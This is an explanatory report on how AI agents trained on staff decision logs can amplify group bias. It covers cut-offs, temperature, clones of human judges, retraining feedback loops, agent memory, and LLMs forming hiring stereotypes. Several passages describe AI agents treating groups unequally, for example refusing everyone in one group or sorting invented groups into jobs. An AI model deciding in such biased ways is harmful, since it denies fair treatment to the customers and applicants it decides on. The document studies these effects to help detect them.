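Suppose staff approved 70% of group A's cases and 40% of comparable cases from group B, while the agent approves 75% and 38%. The gap grows from 30 points to 37, so the amplification is 7 points. An agent with zero amplification would still be unfair, because it would have the staff's 30-point gap.

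The comparison needs held-out cases, which the developer kept out of training. An agent that has memorized its training cases will repeat the staff's decisions on them, and so appear to copy the gap exactly, however it treats new customers. The staff's gap and the agent's gap also have to be measured the same way. An auditor might compare similar customers in the log and find a 30-point gap in the staff's decisions, then test the agent by changing customers' names and find no gap. These results wouldn't show that the bias had disappeared, because an agent that relies on postcodes can pass a name test and still treat the groups differently.

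Measuring both gaps with the same method doesn't correct for information missing from the log. If the log leaves out photographs that fair-minded staff relied on, the agent will appear to have reduced a bias that it actually created.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, use this definition for software that scores students' written answers, and split the result by type of disagreement. In terms of approvals, their formula is

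$$\text{amplification} = (U_A - U_B) + (D_B - D_A)$$

U is the share of a group's cases that staff refused but the agent approves, and D is the share that staff approved but the agent refuses. Cases on which the agent and staff agree don't change the group's approval rate. If the agent agrees with staff on 98% of each group's cases, it can move each group's approval rate by at most two points, and so change the gap between two groups by at most four.

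### From a probability to a decision

In the postcode example, staff refunded 70% of group A and 40% of group B, and the agent learned refund rates of 64% for postcode N and 46% for postcode S. When it granted refunds at those rates, the gap between the groups shrank from 30 points to 10.8. But software that has to answer yes or no often applies a cut-off. If the agent grants every request whose predicted chance of a refund exceeds 50%, it refunds everyone in N and nobody in S. Since 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in N, it refunds 80% of A and 20% of B. The gap is now 60 points, twice the staff's, although the agent's data and predictions haven't changed.

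Of all customers in group A, the agent pays 24% whom staff would have refused and refuses 14% whom staff would have paid. In group B, the figures are 12% and 32%. By the formula, the amplification is (24 − 12) + (32 − 14) = 30 points. With 1,000 held-out cases from each group, an auditor could measure this to within about five points. Reliably detecting an amplification of two points would take about 15,000 cases from each group, if the agent and staff disagreed as often.

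A developer who chose between the two versions by their agreement with staff would pick the cut-off version, which has the larger gap. It matches the staff's decision in 59% of cases, because it always gives the more common answer for each postcode. The version that grants refunds at the learned rates matches in only 52%, because its random refusals and the staff's refusals often fall on different people.

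The result depends heavily on where the cut-off is. The agent would refund everyone at 45% and nobody at 65%, leaving no gap in either case. The result also depends on what the agent can see. If it could see each customer's group, it would refund all of A and none of B at a 50% cut-off, a gap of 100 points. If staff had instead refunded 55% of B, the same agent would refund everyone, removing the staff's 15-point gap. A cut-off amplifies a gap when the predictions for the two groups fall on opposite sides of it and shrinks the gap when they fall on the same side.

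*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) describes an extreme case of this. When the recorded facts barely separate one kind of case from the other, even the best possible classifier can give nearly everyone the same answer, although the two answers were almost equally common in the data. An organization's agent could then approve almost every request or almost none, which would leave no gap between groups but make the agent of little use.

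Voter records show the large-scale effect of always choosing the most likely answer. Some companies that sell these records estimate the probability that a voter belongs to each racial group, using information such as name and address, and then record the most likely group. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, compared one company's labels with the self-reported race of 6.4 million North Carolina voters. The share labeled African American was 28.2% too low. Errors in the probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of the shortfall, and choosing the most likely group for the other 11.9.

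Compared with the company's own probabilities, the labels undercounted voters of color in 48 of the 50 states. One exception was Hawaii, where the largest group is Asian and the labels overcounted Asian voters. Dong and colleagues prove that this distortion can occur even when every probability is correct, and that it disappears only if the model can identify everyone's group with certainty. Drawing each label at random according to the probabilities would get the totals right on average, but would mislabel more individuals. The study concerns guesses about race rather than decisions about people, but an agent with a cut-off turns probabilities into decisions in the same way.

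### Language models and their most likely answer

A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then chooses one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors the likeliest. At a temperature of 1 it chooses words as often as their probabilities suggest, and at 0 it always takes the likeliest. For a model that answers yes or no directly, and gives "yes" a probability p, the chance of a yes at temperature T is

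$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

Organizations that want consistent decisions have good reason to turn the temperature down. For the postcode agent, the effect would be as follows:

| Temperature | Refunds in N | Refunds in S | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 46.0% | 10.8 points |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 42.1% | 20.3 points |
| 0.3 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 30.1 points |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 31.0% | 38.2 points |
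| 0 | 100% | 0% | 60 points |

At a temperature of about 0.3, the agent's gap happens to equal the staff's. At lower temperatures, the agent's gap is larger. An agent that writes out its reasoning before it answers is harder to predict, because the temperature also affects that reasoning. Either way, an auditor should test the agent at the temperature it will use at work.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) confirms the general point that a model that has learned the data accurately preserves the data's level of bias if it samples its answers, but may not if it always gives its top prediction. According to the paper, models that don't explicitly sample can still behave as if they did under certain conditions. An agent that looks up past cases might do this. If it copied the staff's decision in a single randomly chosen past case from the customer's postcode, it would refund 64% of customers in N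 and 46% in S, just like an agent that samples. Looking up more cases and following the majority makes the agent more consistent, but in this example it also widens the gap. With three cases, the agent would refund 70% of customers in N and 44% in S, and the gap would grow to 15.9 points.

### When a small change in staff bias flips the agent

A cut-off can also turn a slight difference in how staff behave into a complete reversal by the agent. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, model staff who wrongly refuse some deserving members of group B but treat group A correctly. Take a set of cases that look alike in the records, and suppose 90% of them deserve approval in each group. If staff wrongly refuse 45% of the deserving cases from B, the log shows them approving only

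$$0.90 \times (1 - 0.45) = 49.5\%$$

of B's cases. A classifier that can tell the groups apart, and whose only aim is to match the log, does best by refusing every case from B. It approves every case from A. Staff had a gap of 40.5 points on these cases, and the classifier has one of 100.

If staff had wrongly refused 44% instead of 45%, the log would show them approving 50.4% of B's cases. The most accurate classifier would then approve all of them, and the gap would be zero. In general, the classifier turns against B when

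$$(1-\eta)(1-\nu) < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where η is the share of these cases that don't deserve approval and ν is the share of deserving B cases that staff wrongly refuse. The less clear-cut the cases, the less bias it takes. Where 99% deserve approval, staff would have to refuse almost half of the deserving B cases, but where 60% do, refusing 17% of them is enough.

Missing records can have the same effect. In another version of Blum and Stangl's model, staff make no wrong decisions, but only a third of the deserving cases from B reach the log. Suppose 60 of 90 similar cases from B deserve approval. Only 20 of those 60 appear in the log, along with all 30 that deserve refusal. Staff approved only 40% of these logged cases, so the classifier refuses them all. A retailer could end up with such a log if staff talked customers in B out of filing good claims.

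The model treats the log as a single source, but some of an organization's staff may be more biased than others. A log in which every officer refuses 45% of deserving B cases looks the same as one in which 45% of officers refuse all of them and the rest are fair. An agent with a cut-off acts like a majority vote among the people it learned from, so it can remove the bias of a minority of staff or extend the bias of a majority to cases that fair officers would have approved.

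These results are mathematical and assume unlimited data, groups with equally many deserving members and a classifier that can identify each case's group. If the classifier couldn't tell A from B, and the groups were equally large, the combined approval rate for the cases in the first example would be about 70%, and the classifier would approve everyone. A 45% rate of wrongful refusals is also far larger than the gap of one or two percentage points that remained in US mortgage decisions after researchers accounted for applicants' risk. A gap that small could change the agent's decision only where the staff's approval rate was already close to the cut-off.

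### The benefit of consistency

An agent that always gives the most likely answer also removes human inconsistency, which can make it more accurate than the people it copied. Psychologists discovered this effect long before anyone trained language models. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using only 11 scores from a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the scores. The regressions never used the patients' actual diagnoses, so they learned only to copy the psychologists' judgments.

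The psychologists' own ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and their clones averaged 0.31. The best psychologist reached 0.39 and the best clone 0.43. Goldberg explains the difference between clone and psychologist with a formula:

$$\Delta = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The first term is what the clone gains by being consistent. G measures how closely the psychologist's weighting of the scores matches the best linear weighting, R_e measures how well the scores can predict the diagnosis, and R_s measures how closely the psychologist sticks to a linear rule. The second term is what the clone loses by ignoring the psychologist's valid insights that don't fit a linear rule, and C measures those insights. With the study's average values, the gain is about 0.07 and the loss is about 0.05.

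Goldberg's other comparison supports this explanation. When he averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, the average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a clone of the average had a correlation of only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so cloning could remove little more.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares five studies, and all of them show the same pattern. In one, graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, while their clones' predictions averaged 0.50. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time and their clones 72%. But Goldberg later reanalyzed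 the data after rescaling some very unevenly distributed financial ratios, and found that 72% of the clones beat the officers they copied.

Dawes compared clones of experts with models that gave each fact a random weight, keeping only the direction in which it should count. On average, the random models did about as well as the clones, and models with equal weights did better than the clones in every study. The experts' main contribution was knowing which facts matter and in which direction. An organization therefore can't take a clone's success as evidence that the staff's weights were right, let alone fair.

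*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and co-authors' study of New York bail decisions, makes a similar comparison with a modern algorithm. The researchers trained a model to predict whether judges would jail a defendant, without giving it data on what released defendants later did. They started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, then simulated jailing more of them, beginning with those this "predicted judge" rated most likely to be jailed. The next most lenient fifth of judges had jailed an additional 6.6% of defendants and cut the study's measure of crime by 9.9%. The predicted judge could have achieved the same cut by jailing an additional 4.7%.

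Part of that advantage might come from combining the views of many judges, as in Goldberg's averages. So the researchers also trained a separate model on each judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases, and these models outperformed the judges' actual decisions too. The researchers conclude that judges give too much weight to things the data don't record, possibly including a defendant's demeanor in court.

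None of these comparisons shows what consistency does to a treatment gap, and it could go either way. Suppose a loan officer scores every file, takes four points off for members of group B, and approves anyone who reaches the bar. The officer's mood also adds or subtracts up to five points at random. A clone with a 50% cut-off learns the officer's policy without the mood. The table shows approval rates for pairs of applicants with identical files, one from each group:

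| A's score without the mood | Officer approves A and B | Officer's gap | Clone approves A and B | Clone's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 below the bar | 0% and 0% | 0 points | 0% and 0% | 0 points |
| 2 below | 30% and 0% | 30 points | 0% and 0% | 0 points |
| 2 above | 70% and 30% | 40 points | 100% and 0% | 100 points |
| 6 above | 100% and 70% | 30 points | 100% and 100% | 0 points |
| 10 above | 100% and 100% | 0 points | 100% and 100% | 0 points |

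If equal numbers of applicants have each kind of file, the overall gap is 20 points for both the officer and the clone, but the clone's bias is concentrated on the people just above the bar. If half of all applicants have files two points above the bar and the rest are spread evenly over the other four kinds, the officer's gap is 27.5 points and the clone's is 50. If only a tenth have such files, the officer's gap is 17.5 points and the clone's is 10. Consistency therefore amplifies bias when many applicants are close calls, and a company could use its own log to estimate how many are.

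### Amplification during training

The examples so far assume that the model learns the staff's approval rates correctly and that the last step amplifies the bias. A model can also amplify bias by learning the wrong thing. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, studied this with image classifiers, using artificial groups so that they could control the bias exactly. They took standard collections of small pictures of things such as clothes and animals, and randomly assigned each kind of object to a positive or negative class. They then inverted the colors of some pictures to create two groups. At one level of bias, 80% of the normal pictures and 20% of the inverted ones belonged to the positive class.

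In this setup, the picture always shows the object, so a classifier that recognized every object would copy the 60-point gap exactly. The classifier amplifies the gap when it has trouble recognizing the object and relies on the group instead.

In the first experiments, the classifiers amplified the bias at every intermediate level tested. Amplification generally grew with the bias in the data, until that bias was near its maximum and had little room to increase. Very small models amplified strongly, probably because they could detect an inverted picture more easily than a particular object. Very large models amplified more than medium-sized ones. Hall and colleagues suspect that large models use group membership to become more confident in answers they would have given anyway. More training data eventually reduced amplification, but so did very little data, perhaps because the models then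 failed to learn the bias at all.

Amplification was strongest early in training, when the classifiers had learned to recognize inversion but not yet the objects. It then declined, with a slight rise near the end. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the classifiers had to detect inversion and the objects formed the groups, the classifiers reduced the bias early in training instead.

To test this explanation, they blended a picture showing the class with a picture showing the group. When the group picture was faint, the classifiers reduced the bias. Once it became more visible than the class picture, amplification rose steadily.

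This last condition is probably the most relevant to an agent. A customer's name or dialect is often obvious from the first line of a message, but working out whether a claim is valid takes careful reading. If a company fine-tuned an agent only briefly, the agent might learn who gets refunds but not why. This is a guess, because Hall and colleagues tested only image classifiers with two classes and two artificial groups. A language model can also already read well when fine-tuning starts, so it may not go through the same early phase.

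In these experiments, tuning a model for accuracy alone left some avoidable amplification. The researchers varied a setting that keeps a model's weights small, and amplification was lowest when the setting was nearly three times the value that gave the best accuracy.

### A rare group in the training data

The models in *BRIDGE the Gap* are more like an organization's agent, because they read text and learn from scores that people gave. The data are written answers to five questions from a California science test. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared students who were still learning English with other students and found that the models widened the gap in how often the two groups got high scores.

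They explain this by how few examples the models had. Only 3.76% of answers from English learners had high scores, and these made up less than 1% of all answers. Training minimizes the average error, so each group influences the model in proportion to its share of the data:

$$\text{average error} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n} \times (\text{average error in group } g)$$

Here n is the total number of answers and n_g the number from group g. A model can do badly on nearly all the high-scoring answers from English learners and raise its overall error rate by less than one percentage point. Its examples of good answers come almost entirely from fluent writers, so it may score their style as if it were knowledge of science. The style is easy to detect. Among answers with the same score, a standard language model's internal representation could separate the two groups with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83.

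A lender whose staff approved few members of a group would give its agent a similar shortage of examples. The study shows that models widened a gap in the science scores that people gave, but the original gap was not necessarily unfair, since the students may really have differed in what they knew.

### A theory with a different measure

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, offer a mathematical account of how a model's size and training affect amplification. They study ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, and a variant that imitates a simple neural network. However, they measure something other than the difference between an agent's gap and its staff's. They compare a single model trained on both groups with two separate models, each trained on one group:

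$$\text{ADD} = \frac{|\text{error on group 2} - \text{error on group 1}|_{\text{one shared model}}}{|\text{error on group 2} - \text{error on group 1}|_{\text{two separate models}}}$$

A value above 1 means that sharing a model increases the difference in errors between the groups. If separate models had errors of 0.10 and 0.14, and a shared model had errors of 0.10 and 0.18, the value would be 2. The value can exceed 1 even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no misleading link between group and outcome. In the theory, this tends to happen when the model has more adjustable weights than training examples, and especially when the number of facts about each case is close to the number of examples. Sharing a smaller model tends to reduce the difference.

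The theory seems to contradict the image experiments on how training time affects amplification. It predicts no amplification early on and, for large models, a steady rise as training continues, whereas Hall and colleagues found the strongest amplification near the start. Both results can be true because the two measures differ, but together they give a developer no simple rule about when to stop training.

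A shared model can also help the group with worse data. Subramonian and colleagues colored handwritten digits red or green, randomly mislabeled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones, and trained neural networks on them. A model trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red. A shared model trained on both did about equally well on each color, because what it learned from the cleaner red labels also applied to green digits.

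The comparison suggests that an agent might correct the errors of staff who are merely careless with one group's cases, if their decisions for the other group are reliable. It gives less reason to expect this when the mistakes all go in one direction, as in a biased log with too many refusals, because the wrong labels in this experiment were random. Modern language models also have far more weights than any company has logged decisions, but they have already been trained on other data, so the problem the theory predicts for large models may not occur in fine-tuning.

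### Fine-tuned language models

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, tested language models like those companies use to build agents. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, to identify people's professions from 3,600 short biographies. In different versions of this training data, they replaced between 5% and 50% of the real biographies with ones the model had written. They asked the fine-tuned model to suggest salaries for real people and to choose whom to hire from lists of names.

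Training on the model-written biographies made Llama more accurate about men's professions and less accurate about women's. The salaries it suggested rose for both men and women, but more for men, so the gap widened. The training data contained no salaries or hiring decisions. An organization that fine-tunes an agent for one task may therefore change how the agent treats people in another, and would miss the change if it tested only the first task.

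The effect of similar training varied across other models. The gap in suggested salaries also widened in four models from Alibaba's Qwen family, generally more in the larger ones. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, suggested salaries rose more for women than for men. After the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 89,600 biographies, half of them artificial, it suggested higher salaries for women and lower ones for men than it had before. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's earlier fairness training may have caused this, but they did not test the idea.

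The numbers of men and women in the training data would not have predicted the results. When the prompt for biographies didn't mention gender, Llama wrote about more women than men in five of the six professions, including software engineering. Yet these biographies led to the largest disparities in its hiring choices.

These experiments compare a model with itself after different training, so they can't show whether an agent is more uneven than the staff it copied. The hiring study by Wang and colleagues can't either, because the "amplifies" in its title refers to a comparison with the same model before post-training. If an agent brought such preferences to a company whose staff never had them, comparing its gap with the staff's would make the result look like amplification, even though the agent didn't learn it from the log.

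Training on human data can widen some of a model's gaps and narrow others. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), it increased one model's gap for attorneys from almost zero to 20.5 percentage points but reduced its gap for fashion models from 26.7 to 6.6. An average over all professions would not have shown either change.

There is also some evidence from experiments with people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, in which interacting with AI systems increased people's own biases more than interacting with other people did. The paper attributes this partly to AI systems' tendency to amplify biases. The judgments studied, such as those about perception and emotion, are simpler than deciding whether to grant a refund or a loan.

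Tenev's mortgage experiment is still the closest to a direct measurement on a real decision log. The model's gap was slightly smaller than the gap in the altered decisions it learned from, but a lender that used a different cut-off from Tenev's could get a different gap from the same model.

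## What happens when the agent's decisions become the next records?

Once an agent is at work, its decisions enter the decision log. If the company later retrains the agent on that log, or lets it look up recent cases, the agent learns partly from its own decisions. The treatment gap may then grow, hold steady or shrink, depending on how much of the log the agent produced and how each round of learning changes the gap.

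A simple model shows how these two things interact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from a real organization. Let S be the gap in the decisions staff make on their own, g the gap in the present log, m the share of new records that the agent produces, and k the factor by which the agent enlarges the gap it learns from. The gap in the next log is then

$$g_{\text{next}} = (1-m)\,S + m\,k\,g$$

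Suppose S is 10 points and the first log contains only staff decisions. The log's gap then changes as follows:

| Rounds of training and use | k = 1.3, m = 0.5 | k = 1.3, m = 0.9 | k = 0.36, m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 1 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 15.9 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 13.8 | 28.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 14.2 | 70.5 | 1.5 |
| Long run | 14.3 | grows until it hits a limit | 1.5 |

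In the first column, the agent makes half the decisions, and the other half keep pulling the log back towards the staff's 10 points. In the second, staff make too few decisions to hold the gap down, so it grows until it can't get any larger, for example because the agent refuses everyone in one group. Whenever m times k is less than 1, the gap settles at

$$g^{*} = \frac{(1-m)\,S}{1-mk}$$

With k at 1.3, the gap stops settling once the agent produces more than about 77% of the records.

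An auditor who compares the agent only with the latest log could easily underestimate how much it amplifies the bias. When the log's gap has settled at 14.3 points, the agent's own gap is 18.6. That is 4.3 points wider than the log's gap, but 8.6 points wider than the gap among staff who decide without the agent. The auditor can make the second comparison only if the company records who made each decision and some staff still work without the agent's advice.

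### Does the effect repeat?

The model assumes that k is the same in every round, which is often wrong. The value 0.36 comes from the refund agent that was given only postcodes and reduced a 30-point gap to 10.8. Suppose the retailer trains a second agent on the first one's decisions. The average refund rates in the log are still 64% in postcode N and 46% in S, so the second agent learns the same rates and has the same 10.8-point gap. If the agent kept relying on the same postcodes, the log's gap in the table's last column would be 4.2 points instead of 1.5. For the gap to keep shrinking, each new agent would need different clues to group membership, related to the earlier ones only through the group itself.

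Amplification can also stop after one round. The 50% cut-off doubled the postcode agent's gap to 60 points, but a second agent trained on those all-or-nothing decisions would repeat them exactly.

A low temperature setting, by contrast, can widen the gap with each new agent. Suppose the retailer runs every agent at a temperature of 0.5 and trains each new one only on the previous agent's decisions. The first agent has a gap of 20.3 points, the second 33.8 and the third 46.4, and the gap approaches 60 in later agents. This fits the theory in *Data Feedback Loops*, since at that temperature the agents' answers don't follow the proportions in their training data. A company therefore can't measure k once and assume it will hold for later versions.

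### Agents that consult their own past cases

When an agent retrieves its own past cases, its earlier decisions can influence later ones without any retraining. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three agents, one that answered questions about hospital records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified attacks on networks of connected devices. When a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output usually resembled the old output.

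The researchers compared four rules for what the agents could add to memory. The table shows how often each agent succeeded:

| What the agent adds to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that an automatic check approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only cases it got right | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

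Storing every case was worse than storing nothing for the first two agents and made almost no difference for the third. The automatic check, which used a language model, let about 1,800 new hospital cases into memory, although the agent answered only about 750 of the 2,392 questions correctly. Even with this lax check, the agent was right more than twice as often as when it stored every case.

These figures measure general error, not group bias. The strictest rule also requires knowing the right answer. The researchers had one for every task, but a retailer seldom has one for refunds. If a retailer's reviewers approved any decision that staff would have made, they would approve a refusal that repeated the staff's bias, and the agent would use it as an example when handling the next customer.

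Some agents store lessons as well as cases, and a mistaken lesson can still affect decisions after it is deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how this could happen. An agent acts on a faulty rule, and a record of what it did goes into memory. When it later draws lessons from its records, it may write the same mistake into a new rule. For example, a refund agent might adopt a rule that claims from postcode S need extra documents. Some customers in S would give up, leaving many unfinished claims in the records, and the agent might conclude that claims from S are often doubtful. Deleting the first rule would not remove those records or the second rule.

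The researchers tested several kinds of memory on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. With one model, Llama-4-Scout, an agent that stored both cases and rules completed 7.2% of the science tasks, compared with 9.4% for an agent that carried nothing over from earlier tasks. An agent that stored cases but wrote fresh guidance for each task, then discarded it, completed 30.6%. But stored rules weren't always harmful. With Gemma-4, the agent that kept both cases and rules had the highest average on the science tasks, 56.3%.

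The evidence that errors pass from old rules to new ones is weaker than the evidence on task success. The researchers found that earlier and later rules were associated, but they say only that this is consistent with their explanation. They did not measure group bias.

Errors in memory can also fade. *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 144 constructed conversations in which an assistant with long-term memory was given a false statement at one point. The error could last because the assistant stored it or because the user's next question assumed it was true. Its influence generally declined as the conversation went on, much as a gap does in the simple model when k is low, but it lasted longer when it entered through memory. Repairing the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, repairing the user's question removed 27.5%, and doing both removed 98.3%.

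Some errors disappeared from the assistant's ordinary replies but came back when the researchers asked about them directly. The study covers only factual errors, but if bias behaves the same way, an auditor who reads an agent's everyday replies could miss a stored bias that affects the next relevant case.

### Models trained on their predecessors' output

Studies of retraining do measure group bias. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) built chains of classifiers where each learned from its predecessor's labels. The first learned from a model that stood in for the original human labels. No new human labels entered after that, so m was effectively 1.

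In other chains, image generators learned from pictures made by earlier generators and supplied the examples for the classifiers. In tests on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, combining the two kinds of chain lowered accuracy by 15% and made the minority group disappear completely. An organization's records can't lose a group in quite this way, because its customers are real people. The chains that passed on only labels more closely resemble a decision log, and they also became less fair. Wyllie and colleagues report that such feedback can cause unfairness even when the original data are unbiased.

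The researchers also let each classifier's predictions influence which real examples the next one saw. The more often a classifier gave members of a minority the unfavorable answer, the more minority examples with that label the next training set contained. A similar pattern could arise if a lender often refused applicants from one group and the strong ones stopped applying. The next log would then contain fewer good cases from that group, even if the lender treated every remaining applicant fairly.

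Newer work on language models shows that the gap doesn't always keep growing. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, researchers trained a small model on human-written biographies, then put it through five rounds of training on biographies it had generated. After each round, they tested how well it recognized the professions of real men and women, and combined the differences between the sexes into one score. When each generated biography began with the opening words of a human-written one, the score rose from 13.2 to 19.4, mostly in the first and fourth rounds. When the model was instead given three human-written biographies as examples, the score reached 18.8 in the second round but fell to 13.5 by the fifth.

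The fall may only mean that the model was getting worse at the task for everyone, which would make it treat men and women more alike. Over those five rounds, its score on a general knowledge test dropped from 42.1% to 24.6%, about what guessing would get on four-choice questions. The paper describes the growth in bias as consistent, which fits the early rounds better than the later ones.

A developer could easily have missed the change, because the standard measure of how well the model predicted its training text improved in every round, even while the gap between men and women was growing for much of that time. The measure probably improved in part because a model's own writing is easier for it to predict.

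Neither study used an organization's decision log, and none of the studies described here follows a deployed agent through successive rounds of retraining. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, calls the pymetrics research the most comprehensive independent study of its kind. It covers four years of real use, but it compares positions with one another, not successive versions of one model. A company like pymetrics would be a good place to look for a feedback loop because it trains its models on a client's current employees, some of whom an earlier model may have recommended.

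### Staff who follow the agent

Keeping staff in charge of some decisions limits the gap only if they judge cases for themselves. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes hiring experiments by Wilson and colleagues in which people worked with a biased AI system. When the system's racial bias was moderate, participants matched its preferences almost exactly, whichever group it favored. They resisted only when the bias was extreme and obvious.

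In the simple model, decisions like these belong to the agent even though a member of staff signed them. If staff adopt the agent's answer in a share f of the cases they handle, the agent's real share of the log is

$$m_{\text{real}} = m + (1-m)\,f$$

Suppose the agent officially makes half the decisions, k is 1.3, and staff adopt its answer in 40% of their own cases. The agent then effectively decides 70% of all cases, and the gap settles at 33.3 points instead of 14.3. If staff adopt its answer in 60% of their cases, the agent effectively decides 80% and the gap no longer settles.

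Cowgill's hiring experiment suggests that influence on this scale is possible. Recruiters agreed with the model 60% of the time when they didn't know its recommendation and 85% of the time when they did. That rise would be consistent with the recommendation changing their minds in about five of every eight cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. Many of the flagged applicants did well, so following the model may have been sensible. The results show how much weight recruiters gave the recommendation, but they don't show that recruiters copied a bias.

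Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that people's biased decisions become training data for the next model, so bias compounds with each generation. The hiring experiments support only the first step in that argument. Whether bias compounds depends on how much of the new data the system has influenced and how the next model uses it. The larger hiring audits found that most newer models had reversed the older model's preference for white-sounding names, which is hard to reconcile with bias growing steadily in one direction.

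The staff's own bias may change too. The simple model treats S as fixed, but in Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people became more biased after interacting with AI systems. If that happened at work, even decisions staff made without the agent would gradually become more like the agent's.

### Preferences formed from the agent's own results

An agent can also develop a gap when its initial records contain no bias. In the simple model, a gap of zero stays at zero. But if the agent produces every record and the first few decisions happen to favor one group by a single point, the gap would grow to 13.8 points after ten rounds with k at 1.3.

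In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed preferences forming this way. The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, adapted a game that psychologists had used with people. The player is a hiring consultant in an imaginary city whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one job opens and one member of each group applies. The player hires one applicant, learns at once whether that person succeeded, and earns a point if they did. The player isn't told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

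The 20 jobs fall into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. To measure how far a player sorts groups into different types of job, the researchers used a stratification index:

$$\text{SI} = 2 - \overline{H}, \qquad H_g = -\sum_{j=1}^{4} p_{g,j}\log_2 p_{g,j}$$

Here p is the share of group g's hires that went to job type j. H measures how widely the group's hires are spread across the types, and the bar means an average over the groups. The researchers then averaged the index over many games. The index is 2 if each group works in only one type of job, 1 if every group's hires are split evenly between two types, and 0 if they are spread evenly over all four. Random hiring gives about 0.25 rather than 0, because ten or so hires per group rarely divide evenly.

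| Who made the hiring decisions | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before it answered | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The human figure comes from 200 online participants, while each model played 30 games under each type of prompt. The models had no systematic preferences in single hiring decisions with no history, and the jobs that each group ended up in varied from game to game. Both results suggest that the models formed their preferences from early successes and failures, then rarely tried other matches. When the researchers offered a bonus for hiring different groups for each type of job, nearly all the models sorted the groups into jobs less than random hiring would, which supports this explanation.

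This kind of sorting wouldn't necessarily show up in a treatment gap or an impact ratio. If each group gets ten of the 40 jobs, all four have the same selection rate, even if every doctor is a Tufa and every janitor is a Weki. An auditor would have to look at each type of job separately.

Players could easily fall into a habit in the main game, because repeating the same matches still succeeded 90% of the time. When the researchers cut the chance of success to 10%, the models usually explored more, but most still sorted the groups more than random hiring would. When success rates varied realistically between jobs, GPT-4o's index was 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first.

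In another version, the groups did differ. Each succeeded 90% of the time in one type of job and 85%, 80% or 75% of the time in the others. After 40 rounds, two models could name the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, when guessing would be right 25% of the time. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help. This is weak evidence for Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the models failed to explore. Even a player who spread the hires evenly would see only two or three results for each combination of group and job type in 40 rounds, too few to tell 90% from 85%.

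Real job applications contain much more information than a group name, which probably reduces the effect. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average. Adding hair color and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42, so relevant information helped more. Most models then came close to random assignment, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed around 0.7.

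Newer and larger models generally sorted the groups more. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* (2026) reports that the trend continued in later tests, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have replaced all three, so the size of the effect in current agents is uncertain.

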